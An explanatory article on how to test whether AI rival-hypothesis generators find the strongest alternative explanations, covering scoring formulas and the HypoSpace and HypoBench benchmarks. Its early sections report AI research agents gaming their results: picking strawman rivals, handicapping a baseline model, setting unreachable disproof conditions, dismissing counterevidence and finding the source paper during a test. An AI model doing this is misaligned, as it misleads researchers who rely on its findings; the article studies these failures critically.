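# Measuring whether adversarially generated rival hypotheses are the strongest available

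## What a rival generator is and what "strongest available" can mean

An observation rarely has only one explanation, so researchers test a favoured hypothesis, the explanation they are trying to support, against rival hypotheses, which explain the same observations differently. A rival generator is a system asked or trained to produce the strongest rivals to a given favoured hypothesis. Current generators use one large language model, or several in assigned roles, to produce a list of competing explanations, sometimes with a probability for each. Measuring whether the list includes the strongest rival is a separate problem, because outside toy problems nobody has a complete list of rivals to check it against.

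Scientists were advised to look for rival hypotheses long before software could generate them. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890) that a scientist with a single theory grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and begins to notice the facts that suit it. He recommended working with several hypotheses at once. In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a procedure: the scientist writes down the alternatives, finds an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), by Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, listed the plausible rival hypotheses that a weak study design fails to rule out, for instance that the pupils simply grew older between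 two tests, or that a group picked for its extreme scores drifted back towards the average. Campbell and Stanley asked researchers to exclude only plausible alternatives, not every conceivable one. But all of these works left it to the researcher to think of the rivals, and none offered a way to check whether the researcher had thought of the best one.

### Why a weak rival pays

Suppose that an AI system designs the experiments and earns reward for those that separate its favoured hypothesis from a rival. A natural reward is the expected information gain: how much, on average, the outcome will reduce uncertainty about which of the two hypotheses is true. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question that stood at even odds. For an experiment that ends either in outcome A or not,

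gain = H(P(A)) − [p · H(a) + (1 − p) · H(b)]

The prior probability of the favoured hypothesis is p, the probabilities of A under the favoured hypothesis and the rival are a and b, and P(A) = p · a + (1 − p) · b. The function H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty in an event of probability x.

Suppose the favoured hypothesis gives A a probability of 0.9, and a strawman rival, one chosen, knowingly or not, because it is easy to refute, gives it 0.1. At equal priors A has an overall probability of 0.5, so the outcome carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing which hypothesis was true would still leave 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. If a strong rival gives A a probability of 0.8 instead, the outcome carries 0.610 bits of uncertainty and 0.595 would remain. The gain is then about 0.014 bits, roughly 1/37 of the gain with the strawman.

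Requiring honest priors does not reliably prevent the strawman from scoring higher than the strong rival. With a prior of 0.01 on the strawman and 0.99 on the favoured hypothesis, the gain falls to about 0.025 bits, which is still more than the strong rival yields at even odds. The strawman becomes the worse choice only when its prior drops below about 0.006. Putting all three hypotheses into one calculation does not solve the problem either. With 0.495 on each of the two serious hypotheses and 0.01 on the strawman, the same experiment yields about 0.034 bits, and nearly three fifths of that comes from ruling out the strawman.

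The figure of 0.014 is correct, because this experiment is bad at separating the favoured hypothesis from the strong rival. A different experiment, whose outcome had a probability of 0.2 under the strong rival rather than 0.8, would yield about 0.40 bits. Finding that experiment takes work, and a system that may pick its own rival can skip the work by picking a weaker one.

Agents already do something like this without any such reward. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of language model and agent software on 100 research tasks and catalogued the failures in the 800 resulting runs. In one forecasting task, the agent reported an error of 5.95% for a shallow decision-tree model and 48.79% for a neural network, and concluded that deep sequence models were unnecessary. The code shows that the agent gave the tree model the recent past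 values of the target quantity but withheld them from the network, which explains the margin. The agent's own analysis then found that the value one hour earlier was the dominant signal.

An agent can also protect its hypothesis without a rival, by setting a disproof condition that is practically impossible to meet. One agent said it would abandon its hypothesis only if more than half of the papers in a corpus already combined three topics, when it had counted only about 0.67% that did. Fei and colleagues found unreachable or empty disproof conditions in 44.6% of runs. The study's percentages are approximate because an AI judge did the counting, and it agreed with human experts only reasonably well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on 50 runs, where 1 is perfect agreement).

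A rival generator is a second system that proposes the rival hypotheses, so that the system that benefits from weak rivals doesn't choose them. The generator is rewarded for how strong its rivals are. The test then depends on the generator, so someone has to check whether its rivals are strong.

### How people build them, and what they measure

The most direct design assigns one model to raise objections. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of research agents from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including a "hypothesizer" with three parts. A hypothesis generator searches the web and proposes a solution to the user's problem. A critic looks for flaws in it. A competitor then uses the proposal and the criticism to develop an approach that counters the original. The generator revises its hypothesis in response, and the cycle repeats for up to a fixed number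 of rounds, after which a model turns the debate into a final answer.

The tests of URSA measure the quality of its final output. The agents wrote code to minimise a standard test function, fitted statistical models to 484 runs of a physics simulator, and designed a fusion target. On the last task, the hypothesizer supplied a starting design and a second agent improved it by running simulations. They came close to the best achievable neutron yield in fewer than 10 simulations, where Bayesian optimisation (a standard search method) needed at least 47. None of these experiments scores the competitor's counter-proposals. The fusion comparison is between the whole of URSA and a different search method, so it doesn't show how much the competitor contributed, or whether a weak competitor would have done as well. The rival hypotheses in the fusion task are also capsule designs, which can be compared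 by simulating them, and that usually isn't possible with two explanations of the same data.

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) goes further in writing opposition into a role. Its system tries to recover laws of motion from simulated data, using proposals from a council of five prompted models. One of them, "Diogenes", is the contrarian. Its prompt requires it to contradict at least one high-confidence hypothesis in every round, explain why the consensus is wrong, and spread probability over several candidates. The probabilities it reports must also "ANTI-correlate with the round's apparent consensus".

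That last instruction is odd if the aim is strong rivals. It may produce them when the consensus is wrong, but when the consensus follows the evidence, probabilities that run against it will mostly favor badly supported explanations, and Diogenes will produce strawmen. In either case, readers cannot treat the reported probabilities as estimates of strength, because the prompt fixed their direction before the model received any data.

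Shetty and Braga-Neto measured discovery depth, the number of successive layers of a hidden force law that the council recovered. They came closest to testing the contrarian when they compared the council with a single agent prompted to attack its own hypothesis with the strongest alternative it could construct. The council reached depth 3 in all eight runs, and the single agent reached depth 1 in all eight. But the council made 92 to 169 model calls per run against the single agent's 10 to 14, it differed from the single agent in four other roles besides Diogenes, and the gap disappeared when they rescored the same proposals under a rule that fitted each one to held-out data. The framework also includes a small court of proponent, critic and judge for contested hypotheses, but it made no model calls in any reported run. The run database records 855 calls to Diogenes, but nobody has yet scored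 the resulting rivals for strength.

Even a generator that finds the right rival may achieve little if the system that receives it dismisses it. Fei and colleagues document a case in which an agent working with slip data it had synthesised declared its hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy. In its discussion, the agent raised the correct alternative, that the synthetic data might be harder than real data, and called it plausible. It then dismissed this alternative by citing a pattern produced by its own way of building the data, a perfect score in a no-touch condition, and a comparison between two quite different kinds of model. None of these bears on the difficulty of the data. An earlier version of the agent's dataset, with a stronger slip signal, had given 100% accuracy, which is strong, direct evidence for the alternative.

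The judge found that in 60.8% of runs the agent acknowledged counterevidence but did not let it affect its conclusions. Fei and colleagues treat never considering a second hypothesis as harder to fix from outside than this failure, because reviewers can't flag a hypothesis that nobody wrote down. A rival generator can supply the missing hypothesis but can't make an agent that favours another one take it seriously. A test of the generator therefore has to score the rivals themselves, not that agent's verdict on them.

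### "Strongest"

To score a rival one needs to say what strength is, and the everyday word covers at least three different things.

"Strongest available" can mean best fit, in which case the strongest rival is the one that gives the observed data the highest probability, P(data | h). This is easy to compute for a hypothesis that comes with a formula, but it is also easy to abuse. The hypothesis that every patient in a trial had a separate reason to recover on exactly the day recorded gives the data a probability of 1, but it predicts nothing about the next patient. Fit also depends on choices in the analysis. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) describes two agents that analyzed the same US health survey, one instructed to show that more vitamin D goes with less depression and the other to show no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods.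 The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first agent's estimate converts to −0.0045 per nmol/L, which lies inside the second agent's interval. Still, each agent reached the conclusion that its instructions called for. A generator that also chooses the analysis could make its rivals fit in the same way.

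A second reading of "strongest" is "highest posterior probability". By Bayes' rule, P(h | data) is proportional to P(data | h) · P(h), so a contrived rival that fits the data well can still have a low posterior because its prior is low. This reading is the best default, and "strength" will mean posterior probability below unless a test defines it otherwise. The difficulty is getting reliable probabilities. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave an agent a registry in which each hypothesis carries an explicit probability that the agent may change only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The tasks concerned which crystal structures a simulated material prefers. Across three tasks, no hypothesis that the agent first rated above 0.7 was ever overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi allow two explanations: the agent gave high ratings only to hypotheses that deserved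 them, or it did not test its favourites severely enough. The registry data can't distinguish between these, because the agent both assigned the ratings and chose the tests. Newly invented hypotheses also entered at 0.35 on average, against 0.81 for those that the agent had merged from earlier ones. That may be fair, since the merged ones rested on more evidence, but a new rival still starts well behind in the agent's ratings. A test of a rival generator therefore needs strengths from a source other than the agent, such as a calculation with known probabilities or independent judges.

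In the remaining sense, the strongest rival is the one hardest to distinguish from the favoured hypothesis by experiment. Each rival is scored by the largest expected information gain that any permitted experiment offers between it and the favoured hypothesis, and the strongest rival is the one with the lowest score. Platt's crucial experiments would be hardest to design against such a rival. This sense of strength has little to do with how believable the rival is. In the worked example, the rival that gave A a probability of 0.8 could be the favoured hypothesis plus an implausible mechanism that prevents one A in nine.

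The hardest rival to separate from a hypothesis is a restatement of it. Shetty and Braga-Neto found an example in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which models run experiments in simulated worlds and explain what governs them. In two of the worlds, the marking scheme gives top credit for naming a "fractional operator" instead of an ordinary power law, but the two are the same force there under different parameters, so no experiment open to the models can distinguish them. Among the model-and-world pairs with accurate motion predictions, all 15 in these two worlds fell short on the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the data could settle every graded claim. A generator that offered the power law as a rival to the fractional operator would score perfectly for inseparability even though it had only restated the hypothesis.

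Whether two hypotheses can be separated also depends on which experiments are available. When a drug is swallowed as a pill, the fraction absorbed and the volume it spreads through affect blood levels only through their ratio, so no schedule of oral doses can separate a high-absorption explanation from a low-absorption one. An intravenous dose can, because all of it enters the blood. A useful rival for choosing experiments therefore has a high posterior and predicts a different outcome from the favoured hypothesis in at least one feasible experiment.

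### "Available"

The other half of the phrase decides which hypotheses a generator's output has to compete with. Call that set the reference pool.

In the broadest sense, a rival is available if anyone could conceive of it. A tester can list every such rival only in small artificial problems. In other problems, they include rivals that nobody has yet conceived, so the tester cannot directly compare the generator's rivals with them.

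A narrower reading counts only the hypotheses that the evidence supported at a given date. This is the fair standard for a researcher who has to decide now, and it means that a hypothesis's strength can change as evidence comes in. In one of Takahara and Mizoguchi's tasks, the agent proposed, with a score of 0.45, that differences in size and bonding between two metal ions can order a crystal even without a difference in charge. Two tests later the score was 0.83. A generator that omitted this hypothesis before the tests made a smaller mistake than one that omitted it afterwards.

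The narrowest reading of "available" counts only published rivals. This pool is the easiest to assemble, but it is biased towards what the field found worth publishing. It also risks contamination, which is a generator's exposure to the answer, or to text that gives it away, before or during the test. A language model may have read the rival in training, or may look it up during the test. Fei and colleagues built their tasks from published papers and withheld the findings, but the agents could search the web, and at least two found the paper behind their task. One of them then ran a different analysis from the paper's and still received full marks, because its conclusion pointed in the same direction. The score does not show how much reading the paper contributed to that result.

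Inventing the problem does not fully protect against this. The force law in Shetty and Braga-Neto's main test exists only in their code, so it cannot have been in any model's training data. But the council had distilled judging criteria from earlier runs, and its prompts included them. The first call of one run already contained the criterion "Includes per-body properties in model", and the existence of a hidden per-body property was one of the layers the agents were supposed to discover. Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge that the shared memory makes their significance figures too optimistic, by an amount they did not measure.

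### Two scores

Given a reference pool and a measure of strength, the most direct score is the strength gap. It is a working definition, not an established statistic. Write R for the reference pool (without the favoured hypothesis), G for the set of rivals that the generator produced, and s(h) for the strength of a hypothesis:

strength gap = max s(h) over h in R − max s(g) over g in G

Zero means the generator did as well as the best hypothesis in the pool. Both terms must be on the same scale, so if s is a posterior probability, the tester has to use the same priors and evidence for all the hypotheses.

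Suppose the best rival in the pool has a posterior of 0.20 and the best generated one has 0.12, so the measured gap is 0.08. If there is also a rival at 0.30 that neither the tester nor the generator thought of, the true gap is 0.18. Adding hypotheses to a pool cannot lower its maximum, so the gap against an incomplete pool is a lower bound on the gap against a complete one. A small gap is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the pool is good. If the generator does produce the rival at 0.30, the measured gap becomes −0.10, and the tester learns that the pool was incomplete.

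Many tests have no strengths to compare, only a target: one hypothesis per case that the tester regards as the right answer. For these the usual score is recall at k, the share of cases in which the target is among the generator's first k rivals. Over N cases,

recall at k = (1/N) · Σ m(i, k)

where m(i, k) is 1 if one of the first k rivals in case i makes the same claim as the target, and 0 otherwise. A generator that lists the target among its first five rivals in 40 cases out of 100 has a recall at 5 of 0.40. The figure can only rise with k, so a generator that lists everything it can think of will look good at a large k and be of little use to anyone who has to choose a single experiment.

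Recall and the strength gap can give different results. The target is usually the hypothesis a field came to accept or one the tester planted, and it may not have been the strongest rival on the evidence at hand. A generator may miss the target but offer something equally strong, in which case both its gap and its recall are zero on that case. Recall also depends on how the tester decides whether two differently worded hypotheses make the same claim. A matcher that is too strict rejects good paraphrases, and one that is too lax accepts a rival so vague that it would match half the pool.

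## HypoSpace: counting the rivals that fit when all of them are known

Both scores are easier to measure when a tester can list every hypothesis that fits the data and a program can decide whether two of them are the same. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025; revised version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) is a benchmark of three small artificial problems where both are possible. A language model receives some observations and proposes explanations one after another. The test has many right answers instead of one hidden in the data, and the main score is the share of those answers that the model finds.

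### Three problems with complete lists

In the causal-graph problem, a hypothesis is a set of arrows between labelled variables, with no loops. An arrow from A to B means A directly affects B. Each observation records which variables changed after someone perturbed one of them. A variable changes exactly when a path of arrows leads to it from the perturbed one. A hypothesis is admissible if it reproduces every recorded change.

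The second problem concerns stacks of blocks on a grid. The model is given a top view showing which columns contain at least one block. Blocks can't float, so the stacks have no gaps and only the height of each occupied column is unknown. If three columns are occupied and each can be one to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible arrangements.

The third is a simplified version of genetics. Each of two parents either has a trait or lacks it, and so does the offspring. A hypothesis is a logical expression that combines the parents' traits, x and y, using operators such as AND, OR and NOT. It must correctly predict the offspring's trait for every observed pair of parents.

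Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a program makes the lists. For the graphs, the program generates every one within fixed limits on nodes and edges, then groups them by the perturbation results they would produce. For the blocks, it tries every combination of heights. For the genetics, it writes out every expression up to a fixed depth and merges those that differ only in the order of their terms, in bracketing, or in repetition such as "x AND x". This works only for small problems, because the number of loop-free graphs grows from 25 on three labelled variables to 3,781,503 on six and more than a billion on seven.

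### A worked instance

Suppose there are three variables, and a researcher has perturbed only A, after which both B and C changed. No arrow can point into A, because it would close a loop. Five of the 25 graphs remain:

- A → B and A → C
- A → B → C
- A → B → C, with a direct arrow A → C as well
- A → C → B
- A → C → B, with a direct arrow A → B as well

Chen and colleagues compute three scores from a model's N proposals, where H is the admissible set and |H| its size:

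Validity = valid proposals / N

Uniqueness = proposals that do not repeat an earlier one / N

Recovery = valid proposals that do not repeat an earlier one / |H|

HypoSpace usually sets N equal to |H|, which is five here. Suppose a model proposes A → B → C, the first graph on the list, A → B → C again, A → B alone, and A → B → C with the direct arrow A → C. The fourth proposal is invalid because it leaves C unaffected, so Validity is 4/5. Uniqueness is also 4/5, since an invalid proposal still counts as new. Recovery is 3/5 because the proposals include three of the five graphs in H.

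If the researcher now perturbs B and only C changes, two graphs still fit the observations. One is A → B → C, and the other adds a direct arrow from A to C. Perturbing C changes neither A nor B, so it rules out neither graph. To separate them, the researcher would have to perturb A while holding B fixed, and the benchmark has no observations of that kind.

If A → B → C is the favoured hypothesis, the other four graphs on the list are its rivals and form a complete reference pool. HypoSpace doesn't single out a favoured hypothesis. It measures how well a model finds explanations in general, without a favourite that might influence which rivals the model chooses.

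### What the models found

Chen and colleagues tested seven models, in versions dating from May 2024 to August 2025. The best models had almost perfect scores on small sets. In the causal problem with four variables, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 found every admissible graph. The table gives mean Recovery at the hardest of the three original settings for each problem.

| Model (version) | Graphs, six variables | Blocks, three columns | Boolean, full operator set |
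|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 99.2% | 95.1% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 79.5% | 85.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 51.1% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 6.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.0% |

Low Recovery can come from wrong answers or from repeated ones. On the six-variable graphs, only 10.4% of Llama's proposals fitted the data. GPT-4o's Validity was much higher, at 72.8%, but only 22.9% of its proposals were new.

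Small differences in the Boolean column mean little. GPT-5's Recovery had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across instances. The example commands in the *HypoSpace* README use 30 sets of observations per run, which would give a standard error of about 2.6 points, several times GPT-5's lead over Gemini.

Since the three best models had little room to improve on graphs and blocks, Chen and colleagues tested them on larger sets. With 160 admissible graphs, all three kept 100% Validity, but Recovery fell to 72.4% for Gemini, 71.2% for GPT-5 and 57.7% for Grok 4. With 125 block arrangements, Recovery was 64.8% for Gemini, 75.2% for GPT-5 and 79.2% for Grok 4. All three would have received full marks on a test that checked only whether each answer was correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mode collapse, a generator's tendency to keep returning to a small part of the range of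 good answers.

The models were also more likely to find simple hypotheses than complex ones. On the hard Boolean setting, GPT-5 found 68% of the admissible expressions with up to three operators, but none of the seven models found any with four or five. On the six-variable graphs, Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the graphs with at most three arrows and 36% of the rest, though for GPT-5 the difference was only one percentage point.

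### A limit on repeated sampling

A simple calculation shows how a strong preference for a few answers limits coverage. Suppose that K hypotheses together hold a share α of a model's sampling probability, and that the model makes N independent draws. The K favourites can add at most K different hypotheses to the list. Each draw lands outside them with probability 1 − α, so on average N(1 − α) draws do, and each of those adds at most one more. Therefore

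expected number of different hypotheses found ≤ K + N(1 − α)

If 5 of 100 admissible hypotheses hold 95% of the probability, 100 draws yield on average at most 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10 different hypotheses. This bound reaches 100 at 1,900 draws, but by then it is far too high. If the other 95 hypotheses share the remaining 5% equally, 1,900 draws yield about 65 of the 100 on average.

For a rival generator, finding the strongest rival matters more than the total number found. If the strongest rival has a sampling probability of 0.001, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 draws is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 draws. But if the strongest rival is one of five hypotheses with a probability of 0.19 each, 100 draws will almost certainly include it, even if they include few other rivals.

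The bound doesn't apply to the HypoSpace runs, because their draws were not independent. Chen and colleagues call the draws independent, but their definition of each task gives the model its own earlier proposals, and the scores make sense only if the models used those proposals. A model that drew independently and uniformly from M hypotheses would find, on average, a share 1 − (1 − 1/M)^M of them in M draws. For 27 hypotheses that share is 64%, but GPT-5 found 98.8% of the 27 block arrangements.

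For 160 hypotheses, the same formula gives 63% for a perfectly even sampler without memory. GPT-5 and Gemini both did better than that on the 160 graphs. Their repeats are still errors, since they could have checked their earlier answers, but they may have come from losing track of a long list more than from favoring a few graphs. A program that rejects duplicates and asks again would partly fix that. Grok 4's 57.7% is below the 63%, so forgetting alone can't explain it, and its sampling must have been somewhat uneven.

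### More randomness, more draws, forced variety

Changing the sampling settings did not help much. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which sets how random each word choice is, on the hard Boolean problems. At temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, Recovery was 46.0%, 49.9% and 50.3% for Gemini, 23.0%, 17.1% and 24.9% for Claude Opus 4, and 8.6%, 14.0% and 10.5% for GPT-4o. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely words, made no consistent difference either.

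When the number of draws tripled, Recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude and fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini. Within a single run, extra draws can only add to the list, so Gemini's drop must come from differences between runs. Claude's gain is much smaller than that drop, so it is well within the noise.

Chen and colleagues then tried to force the models to generate complex hypotheses through complexity-stratified decoding, which asks for expressions with exactly zero operators, then exactly one, and so on. Overall Recovery rose for four of the seven models, by at most 9.0 points, and fell for GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, with DeepSeek-R1 dropping from 25.6% to 6.4%. Four models found complex expressions for the first time. Grok 4 found 17.2% of them, and the other three found 3.4% each. The percentages fit a test with 49 simple and 29 complex admissible expressions, in which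 case Grok 4 found five complex ones and the other three models found one each.

Even these modest gains depended on knowing how many admissible hypotheses there were at each complexity level, because the procedure divided the draws among the levels in proportion to those counts. The testers had the counts from their complete list, but a scientist working with a real dataset would not have them.

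Forcing variety can also make individual hypotheses worse. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) reports a pilot on a different task, in which a model's hypotheses guide a search for the right entry in a taxonomy. Four hypotheses from plain random sampling led to the right entry for 73.5% of facts. Requiring diversity in the prompt reduced the overlap among the four searches but lowered the figure to 66.4%, because individual hypotheses were less accurate on average.

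### Training can narrow the list further

The seven models had no training for this task, whereas a rival generator would earn reward for its proposals. Sinha and colleagues argue that ordinary reward training itself causes mode collapse. In their simplified setting, a model picks outcome i with probability p_i and receives reward r_i, and training follows the gradient of the average reward. The advantage a_i is r_i minus that average. The ratio between the probabilities of any two outcomes then changes as

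d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Suppose the model proposes two valid rivals with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and each earns a reward of 1. The remaining 0.6 goes to invalid proposals, which earn nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so both valid rivals have an advantage of 0.6, and the right-hand side is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. The more probable rival's lead therefore grows, although both earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues say that this happens even when rewards are equal, which is true when two outcomes earn the same reward and others earn less. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

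The proposed remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, estimated from how often it occurs in the current batch of samples. In the simplified setting, the model's probability for each outcome then becomes proportional to its reward. This would suit a rival generator well, because if the reward were a rival's posterior probability, the generator would propose rivals roughly in proportion to those probabilities.

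Sinha and colleagues tried this correction on Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, with a reward of 1 for a valid HypoSpace answer and 0 otherwise. Compared with GRPO, a standard training method, it raised Recovery from 16.0% to 43.9% on causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% on blocks and from 9.5% to 60.7% on Boolean expressions. The 43.9% on causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of batch size and a second setting. The worst was 17.6%, hardly more than GRPO's 16.0%.

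These appear to be the only HypoSpace scores published since those of the original seven models, so there are apparently none yet for the frontier models of 2026. The new scores can't be compared directly with those in the table above, because Sinha and colleagues trained their model on instances of the same problems and sampled its answers in parallel, without showing it its earlier answers.

The correction also weakens as the number of possible answers grows. Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026) point out in *MIPS* that any outcome that occurs in a batch of G samples gets an estimated frequency of at least 1/G. In a batch of 16, an outcome with a probability of 0.001 that occurs once gets an estimate of 1/16, more than 60 times too high. If nearly every outcome in the batch occurs only once, nearly all get the same estimate and the correction has almost no effect. In grid problems with known probabilities,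 larger batches postponed this failure but did not prevent it.

Sandhu and colleagues replace the count with a learned model of the ways to construct each outcome, and their method stayed close to the target on much larger grids. They tested it on grids, molecules and evolutionary trees, but not on written hypotheses, where someone would have to decide which ones mean the same thing before counting them.

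The problem also arises outside training. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* that evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, loses diversity.

### Different expressions with the same predictions

Some of the hypotheses the models missed would make no difference to an experimenter. The Boolean problem has two yes-or-no inputs, so there are only 16 possible functions from parents to offspring, and a single observation rules out half of them. Chen and colleagues examined one instance with a single observation and 40 admissible expressions. Those 40 expressions can make at most eight different sets of predictions. A model that offered one expression for each set would score at most 20% on Recovery, even though every expression it missed would predict the same offspring as one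 it offered.

Many of the complex expressions that no model found are redundant in the same way. Three or fewer operators are enough to write 14 of the 16 functions using only AND, OR and NOT. The exceptions are "exactly one parent has the trait" and its negation. Any complex expression for one of the other 14 functions therefore makes the same predictions as some simple expression.

Chen and colleagues count such expressions separately because they stand for different mechanisms. That is reasonable if a biologist can disable one part of the mechanism and see what happens. If the only possible experiment is another cross, the extra expressions are restatements, and Recovery understates how useful the model's list is.

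The same instance shows that a model's own assessment of whether its list is complete is unreliable. Gemini stopped after finding 23 of the 40 expressions, Grok 4 after 22 and GPT-4o after 9. A keyword search of the models' written reasoning classified Gemini's and Grok 4's reason for stopping as having enough expressions, and GPT-4o's as having covered them all.

### From Recovery to a strength gap

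HypoSpace's larger omission is that it doesn't measure how strong the hypotheses are. Every admissible hypothesis gives the observed data a probability of 1, so only the priors can make one stronger than another. Recovery is calculated without priors and counts each hypothesis once. Chen and colleagues suggest, as an option, counting only the hypotheses whose posterior exceeds some threshold, but none of their scores does this.

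A tester who is willing to state a prior P(h) can compute the strength of each admissible hypothesis as

s(h) = P(h) / Σ P(h′), summed over all admissible h′

and, because the list is complete, obtain the exact strength gap instead of a lower bound.

Five graphs remained after the perturbation of A, with A → B → C as the favoured hypothesis. Under equal priors, each graph has a strength of 0.2. Under a "sparse" prior, in which each additional arrow halves a graph's probability, the three graphs with two arrows have a strength of 0.25 each and the two graphs with three arrows have 0.125 each. A "dense" prior might suit a field where most variables affect each other directly. If each additional arrow makes a graph four times as probable, the two-arrow graphs have a strength of 0.09 each and the three-arrow graphs 0.36 each.

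| Rivals offered | Share of the four rivals found | Gap, equal priors | Gap, sparse prior | Gap, dense prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B and A → C | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| A → B → C with A → C | 25% | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| A → B and A → C; A → C → B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Under equal priors, any valid rival closes the gap, so the score shows only whether the generator found one. A generator that offers only the first graph scores better under the sparse prior than one that offers only A → B → C with the direct arrow, but worse under the dense prior. Offering both two-arrow rivals instead of one doubles the share found but doesn't reduce the gap under the dense prior.

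Whether the models' preference for simple hypotheses is a fault or a virtue depends on how probable simple hypotheses are in the domain. If each extra operator makes an expression less probable, a generator that never writes one with five operators still finds the strongest rival, provided that it finds the simplest. If gene regulation tends to be elaborate, a generator with the same preference may miss the strongest rival every time.

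Some evaluations set the prior by instruction. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) had annotators choose the best of three hypotheses for each question and told them to take the most concise one if several seemed similar. For a real scientific question, the prior has to come from knowledge of the field, and researchers on opposite sides of a dispute may not share one. A tester can at least fix several priors in advance and report the gap under each.

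### A yeast example, and what the list leaves out

Chen and colleagues also applied their scores to real measurements from Costanzo and colleagues' 2016 map of yeast gene interactions. For six related genes, Chen and colleagues took the results of deleting each gene alone and of deleting seven of the pairs, and reduced each result to "viable" or "dead". The number of consistent Boolean hypotheses shrank as they added the results for pairs. The largest drop came from adding the result for two genes that yeast can survive losing individually but not together.

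GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered all the remaining hypotheses, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini each recovered 85.7%. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama proposed no hypotheses that fit. All the percentages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were seven admissible hypotheses and that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini each missed one.

In this case, the models whose proposals were valid found nearly everything, and the others failed on Validity. That doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern of high Validity and poor coverage persists on real data. The case does show that a tester can build a complete list from real measurements after simplifying them enough.

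That list is complete only for Boolean expressions that treat yeast as either alive or dead. It leaves out the possibility that losing two genes slows growth without killing the cell, or that one of the 13 measurements is wrong. A biologist might consider either of these the strongest rival, but a generator would get no credit for proposing it.

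## Hiding a true rule in data: HypoBench and tests where the truth defies expectation

A tester who can't list every hypothesis that fits the data can still use a planted truth, a correct hypothesis built into the data and hidden from the generator. This ensures that there is one true explanation to find. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this method. Language models read descriptions of individual cases and their outcomes, then propose explanations in ordinary sentences.

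### Planting a rule

One HypoBench task concerns college admission. The method has six steps.

1. Choose a rule. The college admits every applicant with an A in Math and rejects the rest.
2. Generate data. A program makes up applicants and applies the rule to each of them.
3. Add noise. The program reverses each decision with a probability of 10%.
4. Add distractors. The descriptions also mention extracurricular activities and legacy status (family ties to the college), which have no effect on the decision.
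5. Hide the rule. The generator sees only the descriptions and the decisions.
6. Score recovery. A judge compares the generator's hypotheses with the rule.

The rule can also be harder. The college may require both an A in Math and at least one publication, or have several separate grounds for admission. In many datasets, a program draws the rule at random, as either a set of weights on the features or a small decision tree. In some, the designers hide the features in the text, so the generator has to infer an author's politics from a passing remark about a court decision.

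HypoBench also has seven tasks with real data, such as predicting which of two tweets people will share more. Nobody knows the true explanation in these tasks, so Liu and colleagues could only check how well the hypotheses predict new cases. A small model fine-tuned on the data predicted 84.7% of outcomes correctly, 8.7 percentage points more than predictions based on the best hypotheses. The gap may come from patterns the hypotheses missed or from patterns too diffuse to put into a sentence. In tasks with a planted rule, the tester can compare the hypotheses with that rule to see what the generator missed.

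The score for planted rules is the hypothesis discovery rate (HDR):

HDR = FDR × RC

FDR = true features found / all true features

RC = average rating, from 0 to 1, of the stated relationship between each found feature and the outcome

Suppose the college admits anyone with an A in Math, more than two strong activities, or legacy status. A generator finds the Math and legacy conditions but misses the activities. It states the Math condition correctly, which earns a rating of 1, but says only that legacy status "may help", which earns 0.5. FDR is 2/3, RC is 0.75, and HDR is 0.5.

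This formula doesn't penalize wrong hypotheses. A generator that also claimed that the college prefers left-handed applicants would still score 0.5, and one that named every feature in the descriptions would have a perfect FDR. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that HDR measures only recall, and they report it alongside predictive accuracy. GPT-4o does the matching and the rating, and it agreed fairly well with human annotators (kappa of 0.71 for features, weighted kappa of 0.64 for relationships).

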